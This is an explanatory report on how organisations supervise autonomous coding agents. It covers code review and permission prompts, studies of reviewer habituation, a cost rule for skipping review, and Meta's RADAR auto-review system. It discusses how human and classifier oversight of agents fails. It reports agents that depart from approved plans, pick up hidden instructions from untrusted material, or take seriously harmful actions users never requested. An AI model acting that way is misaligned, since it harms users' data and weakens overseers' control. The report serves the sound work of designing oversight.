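# Supervising autonomous coding agents: when human review can be reduced and what audit trails must show

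## How agent-written code reaches users and where people check it

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, edits, runs and tests code over many steps with little or no human input. A developer gives the agent a task in ordinary language, and the agent returns a change, a proposed edit to a codebase. The code-hosting platform GitHub calls this a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. Merging a change (Meta's engineers say "land") means adding it to the shared codebase from which an organisation builds its software. Most organisations have long used code review, asking a colleague of the author to read each change before it merges.

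Agents have spread quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of developers said they used them in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, and 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) points out that review used to keep up with the writing of code because a senior engineer could read faster than a junior one could write. That no longer holds, because agents write far faster than people read.

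Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day on average in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September (Anthropic, 2026). If a person spent five minutes on each change, the May volume would occupy about 26 people for a full eight-hour day, and the September volume more than 300. The September figure may slightly overstate the trend, because it looks closer to the best day than to a monthly average. Willison's (2026) commentary on Anthropic's post, also titled *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the post's chart as showing about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on the 9th. Anthropic also sells the tool that produces this volume, and the number of merges doesn't measure how many were useful improvements. Even at 17,000 a day, though, spending five minutes on each change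 would take about 177 full-time reviewers.

An organisation in this position needs to know when less human review is justified and what it must record so that an outsider, such as an auditor, can verify what it did and why.

### The life of a change

In an example like those in Anthropic's training material, a company that handles claims wants to make a small change to its website so that customers can look up the status of a claim. An engineer describes the task, and the agent reads the relevant code and drafts a plan. The plan lists three files to create or edit and the order of the work, which starts with a new address on the server that returns a claim's status, then adds a panel to display it, and then a link in the site's menu. It also identifies a risk. The underlying claims system accepts only 50 requests a second, so the panel has to store recent answers. As proof that the change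 works, the plan requires tests that cover the four states a claim can be in and a screenshot that matches the approved design. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent cannot edit files until the engineer accepts the plan.

The agent then writes the code. According to GitHub, its cloud agent can edit code and run tests in a temporary environment, and can push its edits only to a single branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shared codebase untouched. Each saved version of the work is a revision. The version control system computes a string of characters for each revision, called a commit hash, that identifies it exactly.

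What happens next differs between organisations. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt) describes one team's process in unusual detail, following a typical change through it. The team keeps its code in its own repository, so this is not the process behind the 30,000 merges. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the edits without seeing the conversation that produced them. Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), the automated builds, tests and scans that run on every change. Other agents look for bugs and security problems. A CI failure or an open finding from these agents blocks the merge. A classifier then assigns the change to a risk tier, a class of changes that shares one review rule. The team's tiers require review by no one, one person or two people, and some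 parts of the codebase always require a person.

GitHub's default for its cloud agent is stricter at this stage. CI does not start on the agent's code until someone with write access to the repository has looked at it and clicked a button, because CI jobs can have access to passwords and other secrets.

Few changes merge without further work, because CI fails, a reviewer leaves comments, or someone else's merge creates a conflict. According to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), an agent commonly does this follow-up work on the Claude Code team also, so a pull request may already have been revised when its author returns to it.

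An approval, the recorded sign-off that lets a change merge, is only informative about the revision that the approver saw. GitHub therefore dismisses an approval when new commits arrive, including approvals from Copilot, its AI assistant. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), a setting introduced in September 2026 lets administrators count Copilot's approval toward the number that a repository requires. The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen file paths. Where they turn it on, a recorded approval no longer shows that a person read the change.

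The merge gate is the set of rules that a platform enforces before a merge, typically including required approvals and passing tests. After the gate, Claude Code's changes enter a merge queue. The checks run again there with the change applied to the latest version of the codebase, because two changes that each work alone can still break each other.

After merging a change, the Claude Code team releases it in stages. The team puts new code behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release, and Anthropic's employees use the new code first. It then goes to users who have chosen to get the latest version, and later to everyone on the stable version. The change's author and the engineer on call watch for problems and can turn off the flag or revert (undo) the change.

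This last stage yields two measurements, the revert rate and the number of production incidents. The revert rate is the share of merged changes that a team later undoes. A production incident is a failure in the live system that harms users or the business. The Claude Code team uses both measurements to limit how far it cuts review. It wants most pull requests to need attention from at most one person, who may be the author, as long as reverts and incidents do not rise.

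### Commands, plans and finished changes

A person can approve the agent's plan before it edits anything, approve or refuse individual actions while it works, or review the finished change. These checks address different risks, though people tend to call them all "human oversight". Evidence about one is often little help in judging the others.

Command approval checks what the agent does while producing the code. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. A shell command can delete data, reading a file can expose a password, and an agent that reads untrusted material can pick up hidden instructions in it. A reviewer of the finished change would see none of this, so someone or something has to check the actions themselves.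 But approving actions does little to establish that the code is right. The engineer in the claims example could carefully approve every test run and still get a panel that shows customers the wrong status.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who did not. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the 61% may not hold for developers in general. But the survey compares two habits in the same people, so it is hard to infer that someone who reads code closely also reads permission prompts closely.

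Many users now leave this check to a second model. Recent versions of Claude Code start by default in auto mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor, and in this mode the second model reviews actions in place of the person. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic supported the switch partly with the finding that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure measures only command approval, not how carefully people review finished changes.

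Reviewing a plan before approving it is the easiest way to catch a misunderstanding. If the claims system in fact accepted only 20 requests a second, an engineer who knew this could correct one line of the plan before the agent built the wrong thing. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes plan review as a chance to question assumptions and correct requirements before any code exists. Plan review has two serious limits. The first is that agents may not follow the plan. *Waypoint* cites an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which agents frequently departed from the plans they were given, and poor plans led to worse results than no plan at all. The second is that a plan can depend on facts it does not mention. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about a plan that could not be carried out because of a network restriction, which another team had documented deep in its wiki.

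People also read plans quickly. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, mostly from large software companies, and six described skimming plans, capping the time they spent on them or passing them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work later or expected to inspect the code. Earlier research cited in the paper found that some developers read the code less carefully because they assumed the agent had followed the plan. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common either habit is. Still, the combination should worry an organisation that wants to drop review of finished changes because someone approved the plan, since that person may have been relying on the later review.

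Felder and colleagues built a system that replaces the plan in the chat window with a structured document in which developers can challenge individual assumptions. In a trial with 16 developers, users reported more control over the agent's intended work but also spent longer reviewing.

Review of the finished change is the only one of these checks that examines the code that will run. A reviewer can look for faults, missing tests and edits that nobody asked for, and can compare the code with the plan. But by then the agent has acted, and rejecting its change will not restore deleted data or make a leaked password secret again. Misunderstandings also surface late, after the agent has built on them. The reviewer may also have to reconstruct the intention behind the code, which human authors used to supply. Osmani observes that agents often reason at length about a task, but that their tools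 usually discard this reasoning once the code exists. He quotes a developer who, on reviewing an agent's pull request, felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". He recommends having the agent record what it was trying to do and which options it ruled out.

### What code review is for

Whether an organisation can reduce review depends on what it wants from review. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments. Finding defects was the main motive for review, but the reviews were less about defects than people expected.

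Code review also helps teams share knowledge. Reviewers learn how the system fits together by reading each other's changes, and new colleagues learn the team's habits. The Claude Code team describes this as one of review's two purposes, along with finding and fixing problems.

The remaining purpose of review is consent, meaning that a second person agrees the change may go in. It is easy to overlook because the same click usually covers both consent and the search for faults. Google's practice separates them more clearly. *Modern Code Review*, a study of Google that draws on 12 interviews, 44 survey responses and the logs of 9 million reviewed changes, examined why the company reviews code. Reid's summary in *Modern code review* lists the expectations as education, maintaining norms, preventing accidents and gatekeeping, with developers expecting gatekeeping when the reviewer belongs to another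 team. The researchers later clarified the term for *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023). Gatekeeping covers cases where an outsider needs a project owner's review to add code to the project, or where someone with a certification in a programming language must review code in it. The owner's review is partly a search for mistakes and partly a grant of permission.

GitHub applies a similar rule to agents. When a developer asks Copilot for a change, GitHub does not count that developer's approval toward the required number, so another person has to approve it. Otherwise one person could request a change and approve it alone. Auditors call this control separation of duties.

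The strongest case against human review does not address consent. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can serve every goal of review at lower cost, and that keeping a human reviewer only creates a queue that grows with the agents' output. It also argues that agents can write explanations and update documentation at each merge, which spreads knowledge more reliably than a busy colleague's passing comments. The paper may well be right about much of this, but it takes its goals from Bacchelli and Bird's research: finding defects, enforcing standards, transferring knowledge and keeping the team aware. Permission is not among them, so an agent could meet all four goals and still leave open who had the authority to let the change in. The Claude Code team's goal of at most one human per change has the same gap. If that human is the author, no second person has agreed to the change.

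In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked agents' pull requests in public GitHub projects. The share merged without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for changes that people write. However, in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. They found that the rate of independent review for agents' changes is above or below the human rate depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author checking their own work.

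## What human review catches and how it fails under load

An organisation that stops reviewing some changes will miss the problems its reviewers would have caught in them. Approval counts don't measure how much reviewers catch, because a careful reviewer who sees only sound code and a reviewer who reads nothing will both approve everything. A better test is to plant a known problem and record who stops it. Anthropic ran such a test in 2026 on permission prompts, the requests a coding agent makes before it runs a command.

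### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval had no consequences because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of the classifier that reviews commands in auto mode.

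The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Those figures are enough to work out the full split:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

A person checking every command after the classifier would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. About one in ten commands (110) got past both. Willison (2026), commenting on the result, agrees that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour, but points to the 11% of commands that the classifier missed. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that a missed command matters less.

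The testers also got worse as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

Data from ordinary use suggest the same, since many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. The 97% approval rate for permission prompts proves little by itself, because most commands are probably safe and a careful reader would approve those too.

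Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

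This second comparison is much weaker than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the type of work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the pipeline flags mild problems more readily in auto mode, the share with serious harm will be lower there even if auto mode is no safer.

Anthropic commissioned the experiment and sells the product that came out ahead. The testers' own data was not at risk. People guarding a real database would probably refuse more often, but they would have to refuse more than six times as often to match the classifier. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked, and a classifier that blocked everything would score 100% on this test. Anthropic also doesn't report how many testers met the dangerous command late in a session, or whether they were randomly assigned to.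 The fall from 17% to 5% could therefore partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

The main limit of this evidence for code review is that approving a command is a different task. A permission prompt interrupts other work, and the user has a line or two of text to judge. A code reviewer can choose when to start and can consult the description, the tests and the rest of the codebase. So the 13.6% does not estimate how many faults code reviewers catch. The decline with repetition is more likely to apply to code review, because its causes are older and more general.

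### Whether code reviewers become less careful

Psychologists call one of these causes the vigilance decrement. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a plain dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the session went on, although the task had not become harder. A related effect is automation complacency, in which people check a machine less closely because it has usually been right. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) suggests that reviewing agents' code could produce similar habituation. Complacency probably fits code review better than the vigilance decrement does, because Mackworth's observers tired within a single sitting, whereas code reviewers work over months, with breaks, and most of what an agent submits may be fine.

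*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same lead author, looked for this in public GitHub projects. It covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents between January and July 2025. The study compared each person's later reviews with their earlier ones.

The paper's headline figure is a 14.5 percentage point rise in the approval rate, from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviews by experience to 42.4% in the last tenth. This figure pools everyone's reviews, so the busiest reviewers count most, and it compares only the two extremes. When each reviewer's history is split in half, the approval rate rises from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second. By this measure, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

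Reviewers also left fewer inline comments, which are attached to particular lines of code. The average fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues interpret the two trends together as a sign that reviewers had a growing backlog and spent less time reviewing each change.

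Smaller changes do not explain why approval of agents' changes rose, because the changes did not get smaller over the period. Nor did reviewers become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. But the agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their changes was the right response. This explanation cannot be ruled out, because all four of the main agents in the data received updates during 2025 and the dataset has no measure of the quality of the approved code.

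The drop in comments doesn't settle whether reviewers became less careful either, because reviewers who find fewer problems have less to write. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agent would keep inspecting as closely as before, and they found that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, even if every reviewer read as carefully as ever.

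*Beyond Lexical Metrics* examined the language of comments by the same 400 reviewers. Comment length, vocabulary, references to specific pieces of code and requests for concrete action all stayed roughly flat. The rise in approvals held up, at 6.1 points when each reviewer counts equally, but Yu, Liu and Zhang describe the effect as small. A manager who tracked the quality of review comments to detect habituation would have missed it.

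There is fair evidence that people approve a larger share of agents' changes as they review more of them, but only weak evidence that they do so carelessly. The data also date from mid-2025, when agents were much less capable than they are now. *Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers and giving a second inspection to changes that one person approved in a long unbroken run. Both measures are easy enough to try before anyone knows why approvals rise.

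Practitioners are more certain than the researchers that load makes review shallower. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to code 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, then built a causal theory from the results by hand. In many of these accounts, the volume of agents' code leads people to skim. One writer says an engineer facing 200 agent pull requests a sprint is "skimming, not reading". Others say reviewers skim because agents' mistakes often come in clean, idiomatic code that gives them no reason to slow down, whereas human beginners' code tends to look like a beginner's. Several writers also describe a feedback loop in which people who skim learn less about the system and so become worse at reviewing it.

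These are opinions, some of them from companies that sell review tools, and Agarwal and colleagues present their theory as something to test. Their GitHub measurements seem to contradict it, since the share of agents' merged changes with no human review fell sharply between mid-2025 and early 2026. The two trends are compatible, however, because more projects may have begun to require a reviewer while individual reviewers grew quicker to approve.

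### How often a person looks at all

Habituation matters only where someone reviews the change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and about 23% had reviews only from other agents. A person visibly took part in reviewing only 15.9%.

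The count includes pull requests that nobody merged, and it treats an approval without a comment as no review because the researchers could not tell silent reading from no reading. It is therefore weak evidence that people accept agents' code without checking it. Whether a person takes part also depends more on the project than on whether an agent or a human wrote the code. When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects that had both kinds of pull request, a person took part in 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans'. Silent approval is also an old habit. Earlier research cited in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found that 64.7% of pull requests drew no comments.

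In the shared projects, pull requests written by humans and by agents received different kinds of attention. People were the only reviewers for 25.2% of the reviewed pull requests written by humans and 8.1% of those written by agents. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with fewer than 2% on those written by humans. Someone who gives such an instruction may have studied the code closely or may only have seen that a test failed, and a count of comments doesn't distinguish between the two. Even an approval may not come from a person, since agents sometimes act through their users' accounts, as at the company in *Who Approved This?* (2026).

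Studies restricted to merged changes show similar results, with large differences between agents. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 79.1% of 364 manually inspected merged pull requests showed no sign of a reviewer requesting or making revisions. Such signs appeared in 29 of 49 pull requests from GitHub's Copilot and 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the same account submitted and merged the change in 77.5% of agents' merged pull requests, compared with 57.6% of human ones.

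*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports the opposite for five projects where nearly all the agents' changes came from one agent, Devin. Without approval from someone other than the author, 61% of human-written changes still merged, usually because the author merged them, compared with 12% of the agent's changes. Once a third party had approved, the rates were almost identical, at 96% for people and 95% for the agent. The type of account may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Developers can often merge an agent's changes alone if it works through their own account, but changes from a separate bot account have to wait for somebody to act on them.

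All this evidence comes from public projects, mostly from 2025. A company that requires approval before merging will have far fewer changes with no recorded review, but it may have just as many that nobody read, and it can't tell from the approvals.

### What reviewers find when they do read

A 2014 study of three open-source projects by McIntosh and colleagues, summarised in *Code Smells Detection via Modern Code Review* (2022), found that parts of the software with little review, or little participation in it, had more defects after release. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) collects similar results, including fewer defects where reviewers had more experience and knew the project better.

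The link between the amount of review and the number of defects has not replicated well. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated the 2014 analysis on original data from Qt, one of the three projects, and then on data from Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review changed from one release to the next and depended heavily on which other variables they included. Models that left out review fitted the data as well or better. A component's size and history of defects predicted new defects far more reliably than review did. Files with past defects also tended to have more changes that nobody discussed, which could make poor review appear to cause defects that had other causes.

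This doesn't show that review is useless. Krutauz and colleagues measured things like the number of reviewers, the length of the discussion and the speed of approval, which don't show whether anyone understood the code. But an organisation can't assume that incidents will fall if it requires more approvals or rise if it requires fewer.

Studies suggest that review's effect on defects is hard to detect because reviewers mostly raise other problems and miss many bugs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study of over 1,400 changes made in response to review, in which 75% concerned maintainability, meaning how easy the code is to read and modify later, and 25% concerned what the code does. It also cites a study of Mozilla in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the commits they approved. *The End of Code Review* quotes Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that code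 reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs", at least not deep errors of logic.

Reviewers comment on the behaviour of agents' code more often than these older figures suggest. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) used a language model to sort about 19,000 review comments on agents' pull requests. Functional correctness and changes to logic or features made up 38.5% of the comments, followed by restructuring at 14%, documentation at 11.4% and style at 10.3%. The categories differ from those in the older research, and the study had no human-written changes for comparison, so it can't show whether agents make more functional errors than people or reviewers look harder for them.

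These studies suggest that without review, an organisation would miss many small improvements to its code and some functional faults that nobody else had noticed. Conventional tools would not have made up for this. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) cites research in which static analysis, software that checks code against fixed rules without running it, covered only about 16% of the issues that people raised. AI reviewers can comment on far more than that, though the quality of their comments is a separate question.

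### Where people still push back

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic. Not every rejection means the user found a mistake, since people also reject a plan to refine it or because they have changed their minds. Some of the practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed also admitted to skimming plans. Still, a gap this wide within one product suggests that people's decisions depend heavily on what they are reviewing, not only on whether they have stopped paying attention around agents. Users can compare a plan with what they wanted, which they know better than the agent does, but they often have nothing to compare a shell command with.

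Reviewers of finished changes say they too have begun to look for evidence beyond what the agent supplies. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about which review practices they had adopted or dropped since AI-written pull requests became common. Of the 200 who gave a substantive answer, 62.5% described more active checking, such as running the change on their own machine, trying edge cases or reading the tests skeptically. Several had found that agents' tests could make coverage look complete while missing the case that mattered.

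The respondents also said they would be less willing to accept a change merely because it had passed CI if an AI, rather than a person, had written it. The difference was largest for refactoring, which means reorganising code without altering what it does. 52.3% said they were likely to accept a person's refactoring without further explanation, compared with 19.7% for an AI's. For routine cleanup the figures were 86.2% and 73.6%. It is sensible to be suspicious of refactoring, because an author can easily claim that nothing has changed, and existing tests may not cover the behaviour that did change.

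These are statements about imagined cases, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper limits because the question about AI-written changes always came second and mentioned human explanation. Records of actual behaviour provide some support, though. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents. These averaged 2.5 review comments, against 1.0 for the agents' other pull requests, and 61.5% of the closed ones were merged, against 77.3% for the others.

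Most of that difference in merging came from size, because the security changes were much larger. Among pull requests with short or medium-length descriptions, security made no detectable difference to the merge rate, though a gap of 6.8 points remained among those with long descriptions. Siddiq and colleagues therefore provide better evidence that people resist big, complicated changes than that they recognise dangerous ones. A small edit to a login check could be just as serious as a large one, and these merge rates provide no evidence that reviewers treat it with extra caution.

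When people step in, they often supply knowledge that the change does not contain. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study by Khelifi and colleagues that classified developers' interventions on agents' pull requests. Most were guidance, such as enforcing a project's conventions or explaining its context. Such interventions are uncommon, since the median pull request drew no inline comment, but an automated check limited to the code and its tests can't easily replace them.

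In the earlier claims panel example, what review catches depends heavily on who the reviewer is. The agent tested the panel against the four states a claim can be in. If the claims department had added a fifth state last week without updating the documentation, the tests would still pass, the screenshot would still match the design, and a reviewer from another team could read every line carefully and approve the code. Someone who works with claims would probably notice the missing state within a minute.

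## Sorting changes by risk

A review is worthwhile when the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost. An organisation can therefore justify skipping the review of a change when

p × c × L < R

Here p is the chance that a change is harmful despite passing the automated checks, and c is the chance that a reviewer would catch the problem. L is the loss that catching it would prevent. R is the cost of the review, including the delay while the change waits for a reviewer.

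### A text fix and a payments change

Suppose one agent at the claims company corrects a sentence on a help page and another edits the code that pays claims. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Text fix | Payments change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (p) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance a reviewer catches it (c) | 50% | 30% |
| Loss averted (L) | $500 | $200,000 |
| Average loss a review prevents (p × c × L) | $0.25 | $600 |
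| Cost of review (R) | $10 | $200 |

The company should skip review of the text fix and require it for the payments change. The decision on the text fix is very safe, because the fix would have to be 40 times as likely to cause harm before a review broke even. The decision on the payments change is closer, because if reviewers caught 10% of the faults in payments code instead of 30%, the review would only break even, preventing $200 of losses at a cost of $200.

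If they caught only 5%, the company would skip the review under the rule. But the payments change would still carry an average loss of $2,000, so the company would need a better reviewer or another safeguard before releasing it. The rule only determines whether a review pays for itself, and it leaves out other benefits of review, such as more maintainable code and shared knowledge. It can't determine whether a second person must consent to the change.

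Real values for these quantities are hard to get. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports 305 incidents among 181,052 changes in one part of Meta, or 0.17%. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that about 5% of changes at Amazon's Prime Video have historically caused incidents. Different definitions of an incident probably explain some of this thirtyfold gap, so neither figure is much use to another company. Meta's figure also understates p, because engineers there normally review changes before release and the 0.17% excludes the harm their reviews prevented.

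R is easier to measure, and waiting can make up much of it. The web-hosting company Vercel reports in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that changes to one of its largest codebases took 29 hours on average to merge once they were ready for review. Yet reviewers approved more than half of them without a comment and 18% in under five minutes.

### Losses too large to average

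Averages are a good guide when an organisation can absorb the bad outcomes, but a poor one when a loss could end the business or be irreversible.

The broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, and a technician missed one. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once activated the old code, so customers' orders triggered the old code on that server. The old code could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. Knight made 4 million trades in response to 212 customer orders.

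Knight did not have a second technician check the installation, but the SEC's order does not establish that a second check would have prevented the loss. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) warns against treating the order as a post-mortem, and a second technician might have missed the same server. The SEC also found that Knight had no automatic control to stop orders once the firm passed a set limit on its exposure. Such a control could have made the loss much smaller, regardless of who had checked the servers.

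Suppose, though, that a check would have cost $200 and had a 30% chance of catching the mistake. With $460 million at stake, skipping the check makes sense only if the chance of such a mistake is below about one in 690,000. A firm could hardly establish that from its own records, because it would need about 2 million similar changes, none with such a mistake, to be 95% confident that the risk was that low.

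Repetition makes this worse. If each unreviewed change has a one in a million chance of bankrupting a firm, and the firm merges 1,000 a day, its chance of bankruptcy within a year is about 31%. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call risks of unrecoverable loss ruin problems. Such a risk can look reasonable each time if it is small, but anyone who keeps taking it will eventually suffer the loss. An average hides this because it offsets the loss with gains from later changes, which a bankrupt firm would never make. Taleb and colleagues reserve their precautionary principle for systemic and irreversible harm, such as extinction, and would leave an ordinary company's risks to cost-benefit analysis, but their arithmetic still applies to a company that could go bankrupt.

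An organisation needs a hard rule requiring review of any change that could cause such losses, however low the estimated risk. It can also reduce L directly. For example, capping how much the claims system may pay out in an hour would keep an expensive fault from becoming ruinous.

Amazon has used a hard rule that depends on which system a change affects. After a series of outages in its online store, it began a 90-day "code safety reset" in March 2026 that covered 335 of its most important systems, NDTV reports. Engineers had to document each change to these systems and get two reviews before deploying it. Press reports linked the outages to AI coding tools. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon disputed much of this, saying that only one of the incidents it was examining was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. The rule is reasonable in either case,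 because a checkout outage does the same harm whoever wrote the code.

### How Meta's RADAR sorts changes

Meta has published the most detailed account of sorting changes by risk at scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, while the amount of code in each change that people landed grew by 105.9%. Together, these increases imply roughly three times as much code per developer. Meta attributes over 80% of the growth to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

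Meta's response was RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a series of gates that a change must pass to land without human review. The first gate sorts changes by source, because the later requirements depend on who or what wrote the change.

Some changes come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit in many places. Meta's engineers vet a codemod once if it follows fixed rules, and RADAR accepts its changes without an AI review of each one. The output of codemods that use a language model can vary, so each of their changes goes through the remaining gates. Other changes come from RACER, an agent that works from "runbooks", prepared prompts for one type of task, such as removing dead code or fixing broken tests. To qualify, a runbook must have a clean record over the past 60 days. Each runbook also has a daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes.

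RADAR then sends a change to a person if it touches open-source code, code that requires additional reviews, or code in scope for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), the US law that requires public companies to maintain controls over their financial reporting. No risk score can override these exclusions.

The next gate is the Diff Risk Score, a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Meta built it for code freezes, when the company holds back most changes, such as in the days around Black Friday. Meta (2025) reports that during one event in 2024, engineers used the score to land over 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with minimal effect on live systems.

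RADAR uses the score to rank changes. At a threshold of P20, the 20% of changes with the lowest estimated risk qualify, and at P50 the lowest 50% do. The amount of risk Meta accepts can therefore change even if the threshold stays the same. If all changes became more dangerous and Meta recalculated the ranking, half would still qualify at P50.

| Source of the change | Usual risk threshold | Does an AI reviewer read each change? |
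|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | None | No |
| Runbook on the approved list | P50 | Yes |
| Other runbooks and AI bots | P20 | Yes |
| Person | P5 | Yes |

Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold for bots so far that the score has effectively no influence, and it relies on the AI reviewer instead.

RADAR is thus more permissive with bots than with people, but Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers had the opposite preference. RADAR's approach makes sense because an approved runbook repeatedly makes one narrow kind of change and has a record that Meta can check, while a person may change almost anything.

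An AI reviewer, a language model that reads the code itself, checks the change after the risk score. It looks for signs that the change is safe, such as the removal of dead code, formatting, documentation, added tests, or refactoring that leaves behaviour unchanged. It also looks for signs of risk, including bugs, security holes, slower performance and large structural changes. It accepts a change only if it places every part in a safe category and reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person.

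Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes with a confidence of 8 turn out to be faulty, so it is hard to know how strict that requirement is. Counting refactoring as safe also calls for some caution, because the AI reviewer has to judge whether the code's behaviour stayed the same.

When a bot's change passes every gate, RADAR waits for a period that Meta can adjust before landing it. A person can still reject the change during that period. Reviewers who have no objection don't have to do anything, but the delay protects users only if someone looks at the change before it lands.

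Changes written by people follow a separate path with two steps. The first, RADAR Verification, checks the author as well as the code. Authors must have an eligible role, which can include anyone who has committed more than ten changes in the past year, and must be linked to an on-call rotation that handles problems in live systems. Interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. If the change also contains no blocked files or phrases and passes both the risk score and the AI review, the author can land it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. The second step, RADAR Approval, applies stricter criteria to decide whether to waive that later review. The author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer.

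### RADAR's results and the effect of selection

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that its changes had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes.

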